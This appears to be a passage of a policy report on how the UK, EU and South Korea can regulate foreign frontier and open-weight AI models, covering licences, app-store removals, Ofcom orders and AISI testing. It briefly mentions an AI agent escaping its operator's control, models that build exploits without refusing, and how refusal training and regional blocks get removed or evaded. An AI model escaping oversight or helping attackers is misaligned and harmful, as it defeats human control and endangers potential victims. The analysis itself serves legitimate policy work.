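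Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far put more weight on diplomacy. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent, and he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Because China belongs to the G20, the compact could involve its government, the only one with direct authority over DeepSeek and Moonshot.

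### AI in the cyber security bill

The nearest thing to new legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns services such as hospitals, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming".

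Commentators disagree about how far the amendment reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On this reading, if a British energy company built on an open-weight model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, who runs the technology side of an AI security company, describes a narrower power in *Cyber security* to gather information after an incident in which someone loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller adds that when an MP asked which incidents the clause would cover, the minister had no example ready and said he might need to reply by letter.

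Even the broad reading leaves a large gap for misuse. Moonshot could become a supplier to a power company that uses Kimi K3, but not to one that a criminal attacks with K3. If Miller is right about what triggers the clause, it may not cover deliberate attacks at all, because a criminal who directs a model has not lost control of it.

Smith's main objection is that Britain depends too heavily on American and Chinese models to risk discouraging their developers. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Britain had no frontier AI statute at the time, so other laws or commercial reasons must explain those delays. They suggest that some developers already give Britain lower priority than the US.

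Some members of Parliament wanted an emergency shutdown power. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed regulations that would let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. The government rejected a similar proposal from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good argument about misuse, since an attacker can run K3 abroad and still attack a British hospital. It is weaker for an agent that has escaped its operator's control in a British data centre, where a shutdown might work.

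In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also considering a power to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. When ministers outlined their plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who are the victims of an attack.

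### What UK AISI can test

UK AISI has technical staff and a good reputation but no regulatory powers. It can test a closed model before release only if the developer gives it access. In 2025 the British government announced agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none with a Chinese laboratory. The agreements are voluntary, so the institute cannot require a company to hand over a model, wait for test results or fix a weakness.

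The American government can also obstruct testing in the UK. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from using the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. UK AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with leading developers and the US government.

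Once a developer publishes a model's weights, UK AISI can test the model without anyone's permission. It can also retrain a copy to see how easily the refusals can be removed, which would require the developer's agreement if the model were closed. It still cannot require the developer to disclose its training compute or its own safety tests, or to delay the release. As a result, the institute often sees open models only after they can no longer be recalled, though it sees some closed models while their developers can still withdraw them.

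The October budget gave UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute can use the money to test more Chinese models, and sooner, which would give British hospitals and utilities more time to prepare. It will still need a developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

### Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

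Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now also known as Z.ai, made promises to the British government when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Other signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below that level.

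Zhipu and several signatories from other countries did not publish frameworks by the deadline. In December 2025 METR, an American research organisation that tracks these documents, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The commitments carry no penalty, so the British government could do little except complain.

Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.4 for "safety hardening" is in the spirit of what it signed. But a company can delay a release without saying what would make it cancel one. If it publishes a threshold, outsiders can compare that threshold with test results, such as CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit, and ask why the company still released the model.

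### Which AI harms the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the British statute that most clearly applies to some AI services. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media. It covers services where users can see each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A foreign service is in scope if, for example, it has a significant number of British users or targets the British market. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

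Ofcom opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, on 12 January 2026. People had been using Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and the images were appearing on the network. Ofcom set out to establish whether X had assessed the risk to British users, taken proper steps to keep illegal images from them, removed such images quickly, and protected children from pornography.

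The investigation concerned X because other users could see what Grok produced there. Grok is also available as a separate service, and Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can use it to interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot produce pornography. The illegal-content duties may therefore apply to only one of the two services, even though the same model can create the same illegal image on both.

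Ofcom could treat the Chinese chatbot app Kimi as a search service under this test if it searches the web to answer questions and has enough British users. Its developer, Moonshot, would then have to assess the risk that it shows people illegal material. The government also promised in February 2026 to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, which would cover Kimi even if it isn't a search service.

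But the Act concerns illegal content, and much of the help that frontier safeguards are meant to prevent is not clearly illegal. The priority offences, which services must do most to prevent, include terrorism, child sexual abuse, intimate image abuse, fraud and the illegal sale of weapons. A service that showed users a terrorist bomb-making manual could breach its duties. Hacking is not a priority offence, and security researchers lawfully write exploits like the ones GLM-5.2 built for CAISI. The Act does not require developers to find out whether their models can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a network.

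Ofcom's more recent work has covered issues similar to those in the Grok case. In September it updated its codes on detecting intimate image abuse, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026).

### 4chan and the unpaid fine

Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board, shows what can happen when a foreign service refuses to cooperate. Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and received no satisfactory reply. In October 2025 it fined the site £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. A lawyer for 4chan said the site would not pay. In March 2026 Ofcom imposed further fines totalling £520,000, most of it for failing to check users' ages.

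4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their right to free speech under the US Constitution and that a British regulator had no authority over an American company operating lawfully at home.

Ofcom has trouble collecting its fines, whatever an American court decides about free speech. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, and 4chan says it has no operations in Britain. Moonshot could also ignore a British fine. Parliament expected some companies to refuse, so the Act also lets Ofcom act against the businesses that connect a service to its users.

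### Court orders against a foreign chatbot

Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order, which requires companies that support a service to stop dealing with it. Those companies can include payment providers, advertising networks and search engines. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, Ofcom can ask for an access restriction order against companies that control access to the service, such as internet providers and app stores.

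Ofcom can apply to the court only if the service has broken one of its duties and is still breaking it. Normally Ofcom first investigates and orders the company to comply, then applies to the court if the company ignores the order or does not pay its fine. It can apply earlier if the company would probably ignore Ofcom's order or if the risk of harm is serious enough. The court can make interim orders in urgent cases.

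| Company that receives the order | Effect on a foreign chatbot | Effect on downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Stops British customers from paying for it | None if the download is free |
| App store | Removes the app in Britain, but not the website | None |
| Internet provider | Blocks the service for people who do not evade the block | Blocks new downloads from that site, but leaves existing copies |

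The orders would work fairly well against a company like Moonshot, because it sells subscriptions and API access. Losing card payments from Britain would cost it money, and most people would not look for a way around a blocked website. Regulators elsewhere have already used privacy law to get DeepSeek's app removed from app stores. But to obtain an order, Ofcom would have to prove a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess the risk of illegal content. The fact that Kimi helps people write exploits would not be enough by itself.

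The Act is much harder to apply to downloadable weights. Moonshot does not run a social network or a search engine by uploading a file to Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself may count as a regulated service, because its users share files with one another and the Act's definition of content includes data of any kind. If so, it would have duties if a model file were itself illegal to supply. The government's Crime and Policing Bill proposed to outlaw tools made for generating child sexual abuse images, which would include weights trained for that purpose. K3 is a general-purpose model that is lawful to own and share, so Hugging Face breaks no duty under the Act by hosting it.

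Even if Parliament changed the law to cover K3, an order against Hugging Face would be a clumsy remedy. British internet providers would probably have to block the whole site, which thousands of researchers and companies use for other models. Someone determined to misuse K3 could still download it through a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, or get a copy from someone who already had one.

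Ofcom would have more influence over a British company that downloads K3 and offers it to the public as a chatbot. That company controls the service and would be its provider under the Act, so Ofcom could fine it and expect to collect. The company's duties would still concern illegal content, and they would not apply to someone who runs K3 privately.

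## Licences and releases that leave out Europe

A developer can also avoid a regulator by not offering its model in that regulator's territory. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, excluded Europe in its open-weight licences from late 2024, and Meta did something similar with some of its Llama models. In both cases, people in Europe could still get the model files.

### Tencent's Hunyuan licence

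In September 2025 Tencent (2025) released HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator, under a licence that opens with a notice in capital letters that the agreement "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Tencent defines the licence's "Territory" as the world except those places, and grants the right to use, copy, alter and distribute the model only within it.

Tencent also forbids licensees to use, copy, modify, distribute or display the model or its output outside the Territory, and calls any such use "unlicensed and unauthorized". Read literally, this rule bars a designer in Tokyo who makes a picture with the model from showing it in Paris, although Tencent states in the same document that it claims no rights in users' output. The exclusion also covers any distilled model, meaning a new model trained on Hunyuan's output to imitate it.

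Anyone who passes the model on must require recipients to follow Tencent's acceptable use policy. The first item on that policy's list of forbidden uses is use outside the Territory, and the tenth is writing malware. If a user breaks the terms, Tencent can end the licence and demand that the user delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of Hong Kong.

These restrictions did not keep the files out of Europe. Tencent's licence lists the public GitHub and Hugging Face pages that carry the model. *Hunyuan* (2026), an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, links directly to the weights of Hunyuan-7B, a language model under the Hunyuan community licence. The Dutch Research Council helps to fund the index.

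The terms probably had the most effect on people who read them and took them seriously. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image-generation software, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could make videos with Tencent's model and upload them to YouTube, or should avoid it altogether.

Tencent's November 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large excluded only the EU. Its HunyuanVideo licence of 3 December also excluded the United Kingdom and South Korea, and Tencent (2025) kept all three exclusions in its January licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0.

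### Tencent's change of course in 2026

Tencent dropped the exclusion from its main language models during 2026. It published the weights of an early version of Hy3 on 23 April under its own community licence, according to the model card, *Hy3 preview*. The full version followed under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants its rights worldwide. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* calls this a reversal that removed the preview's geographical restrictions. On Tencent's download page for Hy3, a user in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback and lifting the block.

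Tencent then released the weights of its flagship, Hy4, on 20 November under Apache 2.0, which does not exclude Europe, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The European Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than three months earlier. This timing suggests that Tencent's earlier exclusion of Europe was not mainly an attempt to avoid the AI Act.

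Hy4 may be large enough to count as a model with systemic risk. It has 49 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and would cross the European compute threshold if trained on about 34 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used. If Tencent used that many, it must notify the Commission and assess how people could misuse the model.

Tencent is also easier to fine than Moonshot AI. Tencent Cloud (2026) announced in March that it was opening its third data-centre zone in Germany. European users of QClaw, a Tencent AI application, contract with a Dutch subsidiary, according to Tencent's service agreement. The group had revenue of about $90 billion in 2024, so a fine of 3 per cent would be about $2.7 billion.

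Tencent has also returned to South Korea, where it says it is working with Cafe24, an e-commerce platform, to offer Hy3 to businesses. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, so Tencent's exclusion of the country also ended after the rules began.

Tencent tried to limit misuse of Hy4 everywhere. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company said it had filtered material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data. In principle, this should last longer than refusal training once the weights are public, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas a model trained to refuse still has it. How well filtering works for hacking is uncertain, because the claim to have filtered the data is Tencent's own and a model that programs well may work out much of what was removed.

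### Meta's exclusion of European developers

Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Two of the models could interpret images as well as text, and Meta did not license these to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. It kept the rule for Llama 4 in April 2025. All the Llama 4 models handle images, so the rule covered the whole release.

Meta's rule depends on who the licensee is, while Tencent's depends on where the use takes place. Meta also made an exception for end users, so a company in Texas could sell a product built on Llama 4 to people in Berlin, but a company in Berlin could not build the same product.

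Meta had announced the policy in July 2024, when it told the news site Axios that it would hold back its multimodal models because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train on what Europeans posted on Facebook and Instagram, and the Irish data protection regulator had asked it to wait. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where privacy law is nearly identical but the company said it saw less uncertainty.

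Meta's other releases support this explanation. In the same month, it published Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, and let Europeans use it. Meta had trained that model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The image-reading Llama 3.2 models were much smaller. A company trying to avoid misuse duties would have held back the larger model and released the smaller ones.

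The privacy dispute had eased by the time Meta released Llama 4. Nine days later, the company announced that it would begin training on public posts by adults in the EU. It gave no separate reason for excluding European developers from Llama 4, so the privacy explanation is much better documented for the 2024 models than for the 2025 ones.

### Who answers for an excluded model

If a developer excludes Europe but another company sells a product there that contains the model, nobody might be responsible for the model under the AI Act. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines close this gap by treating the company that sells the product as the model's provider, if the original developer has excluded the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way".

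A licence's exclusion of the Union has to cover both distribution and use there, including use inside other companies' products. Tencent's old licence seems to do this. Meta's probably does not, because it expressly allows Europeans to use products that contain Meta's models. If a Texan company sells a product built on Llama 4 in Berlin, Meta is probably still the model's provider.

A hypothetical small company in Porto, with twelve employees and annual sales of €2 million, sells software that reads customs documents. Its programmer in Belgrade, outside the EU, downloads an open-weight model whose licence excludes the EU. The model's developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens with 60 billion active parameters, which comes to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. When the company builds the model into its software and sells that software in Portugal, it becomes, under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose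 model with systemic risk.

| Duty | Can the Porto company meet it? |
|---|---|
| Document how the developer trained the model | Only as far as the developer has published it |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No, unless the developer has released one |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | It can write one, but the training is already over |
| Notify the Commission that the model passed the compute threshold | Yes, if it can find or estimate the figures |
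| Test the model for dangerous abilities | It has the weights but probably not the specialists or the hardware |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, for its own customers |

The waiver for open-source models does not apply, because this model carries systemic risk and because a licence that bars a whole region is not free and open. The maximum fine is €15 million, more than seven times the company's annual sales, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. The developer could also sue the company, which has no licence to use the model in Portugal. It would be sensible for the company to switch to a model like Hy4, whose licence does not exclude the region.

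The example is less certain if the programmer works in Porto and downloads the file there. The Commission wrote its rule for models that first reach the other company outside the Union, but an upload that people in the Union can download also counts as placing the model on the market. A developer that writes "not for Europe" in the licence but leaves the file available for download there fits both descriptions. The guidelines do not specify whether an exclusion needs a technical block to count.

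### What each method of exclusion stops

A licence term is the cheapest way for a developer to exclude a region. The developer can also block network addresses by having the server look up the country of each visitor's internet address and refuse visitors from the excluded region. It can check accounts by requiring evidence of location, such as a telephone number, a payment card or a company registration. Or it can release the model elsewhere first and in Europe later.

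| Method | Ordinary user | Company with lawyers | Determined misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence term | Stops the few who read and obey it | Usually stops it | No effect |
| Network-address block | Stops most people | Stops it | Costs him a few minutes with a virtual private network |
| Account checks | Stop people without foreign details | Stop it | Hosted service: he needs a false or borrowed account. Weights: he needs a copy from someone who passed |
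| Delayed launch | Has to wait | Waits or buys from a competitor | Hosted service: he needs an account abroad. Weights: no effect once they are public anywhere |

Developers can combine these methods. Meta required people to request access on Hugging Face before downloading Llama 3.2's image-reading models, and it rejected requests from the EU. But people elsewhere who had obtained the weights uploaded them again under other accounts. Blocks and account checks work much better for a hosted service, because the company can repeat the check each time someone uses the model.

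All four methods depend on where the user is, so even a perfect EU block would protect Europeans only from misuse by people in the EU.

Companies with lawyers are the exception in the table because a licence clause is often enough to stop them from using a model. They have assets to lose and customers who ask about licences, and under the Commission's guidelines they could become the model's provider. Excluding Europe in a licence therefore mainly keeps a model out of legitimate European business.

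### What is known about motives

Privacy law is the best-documented reason for leaving out Europe. Meta's statement is one example. In another, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish regulator complained that it had not seen a privacy assessment, then launched it a month later with some changes. Apple cited competition law in June 2024, when it said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open up to competitors. The features reached European iPhones the following spring.

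Tencent's licences give no reason for the exclusions, so its motive has to be inferred. The AI Act plausibly explains the Hunyuan-Large licence, which excluded only the EU and came out three months after the Act entered into force. The Act does not explain well why Tencent added Britain a month later, since Britain had no AI statute and had introduced no bill for one. South Korea's parliament passed its AI law on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after Tencent began to exclude the country, so Tencent may have anticipated it.

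All three excluded places have strict privacy laws with fines linked to turnover. The exclusion therefore fits a worry about personal data better than one about misuse tests, but some countries that Tencent did not exclude have such laws too. Tencent may also have been worried about copyright, particularly for image and video models, whose training data may include protected work. Its reasons for removing the exclusion are hardly clearer. Users had complained and Tencent wanted wider adoption, and either could have been reason enough.

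No developer in these cases has said that it left out Europe to avoid testing a model for misuse. Companies have little reason to admit that motive, so their silence is weak evidence against it. Meta released its largest model in Europe, and Tencent returned after enforcement began. These decisions are better evidence against that motive, because both companies could have avoided the added exposure to the safeguard rules.

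### Claude Mythos Preview and the European authorities

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most of the world in spring 2026 for a different reason. The model was far better at hacking than earlier models, so Anthropic gave it only to selected technology and cyber security companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. According to The Decoder, UK AISI was the only public body in Europe that had tested the model directly.

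In May, after several meetings with Anthropic, the Commission had no access to Anthropic's model. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided a reporter's question about whether it had asked for access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, and Regnier said a similar offer would be an ideal outcome of the talks with Anthropic. The Commission had not decided who would use OpenAI's model, but the candidates included the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Regnier gave no details when Politico asked how the Commission would keep such a model from leaking.

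Anthropic restricted Mythos to partners it chose, and a company in Brazil had no better chance of access than one in Belgium. CAISI's tests support Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction, since Mythos was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. A restricted release also has commercial advantages, such as close relations with large customers, but Anthropic would have earned more in the short term by selling the model to everyone.

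The restriction worked because Anthropic kept the weights, which meant nobody in Europe could download Mythos and ignore a licence. Because of the restriction, European defenders outside the programme could not use the model to check their own systems, and officials had to judge a danger they could not examine. The Commission could not yet compel access because its enforcement powers began only in August. A US government order, not Anthropic's release plan, caused a separate interruption in June.

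Even with those powers, the Commission can test a model like Mythos only if the company has placed it on the Union market. Giving one European customer access through an API could be enough. The guidelines also count a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer that gives a dangerous model to a few American partners and keeps it out of its own services might still fall outside the Act.

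### Whether exclusion is a success for the law

European officials could reasonably see an exclusion as a sign that the law has force. A company gives up European customers only if it thinks serving them could cost more than losing them. Its model then stays out of most European products, and under the Commission's guidelines someone in Europe is responsible for the products that do contain it. This view is largely right for privacy law. Meta and Google both changed their plans because of the Irish regulator, and Google changed its product before launching.

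Safeguard rules are harder to defend this way, because they are mainly meant to make the developer test a model and reduce its dangers before release. If Tencent is not the provider, the Commission cannot demand its training records or make it fix anything, and the Porto company cannot do that work in its place. Meanwhile, the weights circulate in Europe and everywhere else. Officials also lose oversight of a closed model like Mythos, but the public keeps most of the protection, which is lost when the weights are open.

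When a licence excludes Europe, regulators lose least if the developer would have ignored the Commission anyway. They lose more with a company like Tencent, which has a Dutch subsidiary and German data centres and would have good reason to reply to the AI Office's letters. Such a company could use a few lines in a licence to keep a particular model outside the safeguard rules while still selling other services in Europe.

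The Commission could amend its guidelines so that a licence's exclusion of Europe counts only if the developer also blocks downloads from the Union and takes reasonable steps against copies. Developers could then no longer use a licence term to avoid a provider's duties while still supplying the model to Europeans. A determined misuser would still get the model, and some hobbyists would lose access to it.

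## App-store removals and blocks of the DeepSeek app

In the first half of 2025, regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany used privacy law to try to keep DeepSeek's chatbot app out of their countries, at least until the company changed how it handled personal data. None of them forced an app store to remove it. DeepSeek itself withdrew the app in Italy and suspended downloads in South Korea on the regulator's advice, while Apple and Google refused to block it in Germany.

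### Italy's order

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It said it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to it.

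The Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in either store, but found that the website still worked and existing users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of anyone in Italy.

In the order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante found that DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English and had not explained its legal basis for each use of data. It also found that DeepSeek had failed to appoint a representative in the EU, to protect data stored in China as the GDPR requires, and to answer the main questions. Disobeying the order is a crime under Italian law and can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

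Only DeepSeek had to act on the order. It covers the website and related services as well as the app, so it is formally much broader than a store removal. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators responded to the company, reports that the order was still in force after a year. The Garante does not appear to have lifted it since.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato, which was examining whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek filed a written defence in September 2025 and answered the authority's questions. The authority closed the case that December after DeepSeek made commitments on its warnings, according to Cordone's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. This cooperation suggests that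 DeepSeek had not given up on Italy.

### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began inspecting DeepSeek soon after it launched there in January 2025. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not taken full account of Korean privacy rules and accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads. The app was removed from the Korean versions of both stores on the evening of 15 February.

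People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website remained accessible, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The commission advised existing users not to enter personal information.

The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud company in the same group as TikTok. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the service and had stopped sending prompts on 10 April, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

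The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean. Users could now refuse to have their data shared with companies in China and the United States, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the commission had let DeepSeek choose when to restore the app, and that DeepSeek had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations by the time it did. No later suspension is publicly known.

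### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, objected to DeepSeek storing German users' data in China. Article 46 of the GDPR requires special safeguards when a company transfers personal data to a country whose privacy protection the EU has not recognised as adequate, such as China. On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to put such safeguards in place, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from the German app stores, but DeepSeek did none of these.

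Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not have enforced the fine in China, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Instead, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June, and announced this in *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025).

Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. The Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include an app through which a company provides an unlawful service. Apple and Google did not have to agree with Kamp, but they had to acknowledge the notice, examine it promptly and objectively, and tell her their decision and how she could contest it.

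A store that rejects a notice takes some legal risk. Under Article 6, a platform is not liable for illegal material that others put on it if it does not know about the material or removes it quickly after finding out. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A store that lost this protection would be liable only if somebody sued it under another law and won.

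The illegality here was far from obvious. Theodore Christakis, who co-wrote the study above, doubts that DeepSeek made an unlawful "transfer", according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. Under guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators, a foreign company that collects data directly from Europeans is not transferring it. Kamp says that DeepSeek passes the data on to other Chinese companies that process it, which may answer this objection. But a store could hardly settle that question without a detailed legal examination, which the Act does not require of it.

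Google had said by August that it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Kamp's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, confirms that both eventually refused. Kamp planned to file a complaint through the stores' internal procedures under Article 20, and perhaps then go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, which cannot bind the stores. No outcome had become public by early December 2026, and neither store is known to have removed the app in Germany.

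*Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre*, a German trade report, raises the question of whether the stores apply a double standard, since Apple has often been quick to remove apps in China when the authorities object. Apple may treat the cases differently because it risks much more by refusing the Chinese authorities than by refusing a notice from Berlin.

Christakis would reserve notices for ordinary illegal content. When a company has no base in the EU and will not cooperate, he proposes sending the store a formal order under Article 9, which it could challenge in court but not simply decline. Kamp may not be able to issue one, because Article 9 sets out what an order must contain but the power to make it has to come from another law. The GDPR mainly gives regulators powers over companies that process the data in question, and Apple probably does not process DeepSeek's chat data merely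 by offering the app.

### What the removals left open

None of the three regulators appears to have published user numbers from before and after its action, so the effect on use is hard to measure. Broader figures are also hard to interpret. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose 960 per cent in the nine months after it released its R1 model, but the app was new and started from a low base. They also cite Microsoft research that puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 43 per cent in Russia and 11 to 18 per cent in parts of Africa. Its share in the West stayed low, which they attribute to regulatory friction.

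Store removals can explain only a small part of this pattern. The app stayed in the German stores and was absent from the Korean ones for only ten weeks. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Belarus or Russia, so DeepSeek faces less competition there than in Italy. Bans on government devices and press coverage of the investigations may also have discouraged people in the West from using the app.

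It is easier to establish which routes to DeepSeek's models stayed open.

| Route | Does a store removal close it? | Does the Italian order cover it? | Whose safeguards apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App already on a phone | No, though updates may stop | Yes | DeepSeek's |
| DeepSeek's website | No | Yes | DeepSeek's |
| DeepSeek's API | No | Probably | DeepSeek's, plus any the customer adds |
| Another company's app that runs the model on its own servers | No | No | That company's |
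| Downloaded weights | No | No | Only refusal training, until someone removes it |

The other companies' apps appeared quickly. Perplexity, an American search company, offered R1 from servers outside China within days of the model's release.

The last two routes keep users' data away from DeepSeek, but they also leave the company unable to control misuse. A regulator that pushed users from the app to the weights would therefore solve the problem Kamp complained of but make it harder to stop someone who wants help with an attack. Most people who lose a free chatbot will probably switch to another, and the few who want a model without safeguards already had little reason to use the official app.

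### Why DeepSeek changed more for Korea

Christakis and Raj call DeepSeek's behaviour "selective engagement". They think it cooperated in Korea because Korea's regulator had a record of tough enforcement and because the company cared about the market. The regulator's chairman, Ko Hak-su, said in March 2025 that DeepSeek had told him it considered the Korean market important, according to Asia Business Daily.

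Korea also asked for changes that were easier to make. DeepSeek could translate a policy, add an opt-out and stop sending prompts to Volcano Engine while continuing to run its service from China. Kamp wanted it to stop sending data to China or show that the data had European-level protection there. Showing this is probably impossible for any Chinese company, since she objected to the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access to company data. To satisfy her, DeepSeek would have needed servers outside China and a way to keep its staff in Hangzhou from accessing the data.

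This explanation works less well for Italy, where several of the breaches were as easy to fix as the Korean ones. The Garante had also temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and it lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let people opt out of having their data used for training. The regulator had the same powers in both cases, but OpenAI wanted Italian customers, while DeepSeek at first denied having any.

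DeepSeek named an EU representative under the GDPR in late May 2025, about four months after the Italian order. By then authorities in about a dozen other EU countries had opened inquiries or received complaints, and Kamp had sent her request, so the Italian order may not have prompted the appointment.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea now has a law that addresses misuse more directly. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a foreign AI company without a Korean office to name a representative in the country if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea. DeepSeek doesn't publish its financial accounts, but it sells API access worldwide and could well meet the threshold for AI service revenue.

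The representative deals with the science ministry on the company's behalf and submits the results of the company's safety work. If the representative breaks these duties, the law treats the company as having broken them. This gives the ministry someone in Korea to question, much as the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office someone to question in the EU.

The duty to assess and reduce a model's risks applies only above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same threshold as in the American state laws. By the earlier estimates, DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about a tenth of that. DeepSeek might therefore have to appoint a representative but have no safety results to submit.

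The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but ignoring the order carries the same maximum fine. The Act gives the ministry no specific power over app stores. If DeepSeek refused to comply, Korea's privacy commission would probably still have more influence over it than the ministry would.

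### Removing an app over missing safeguards

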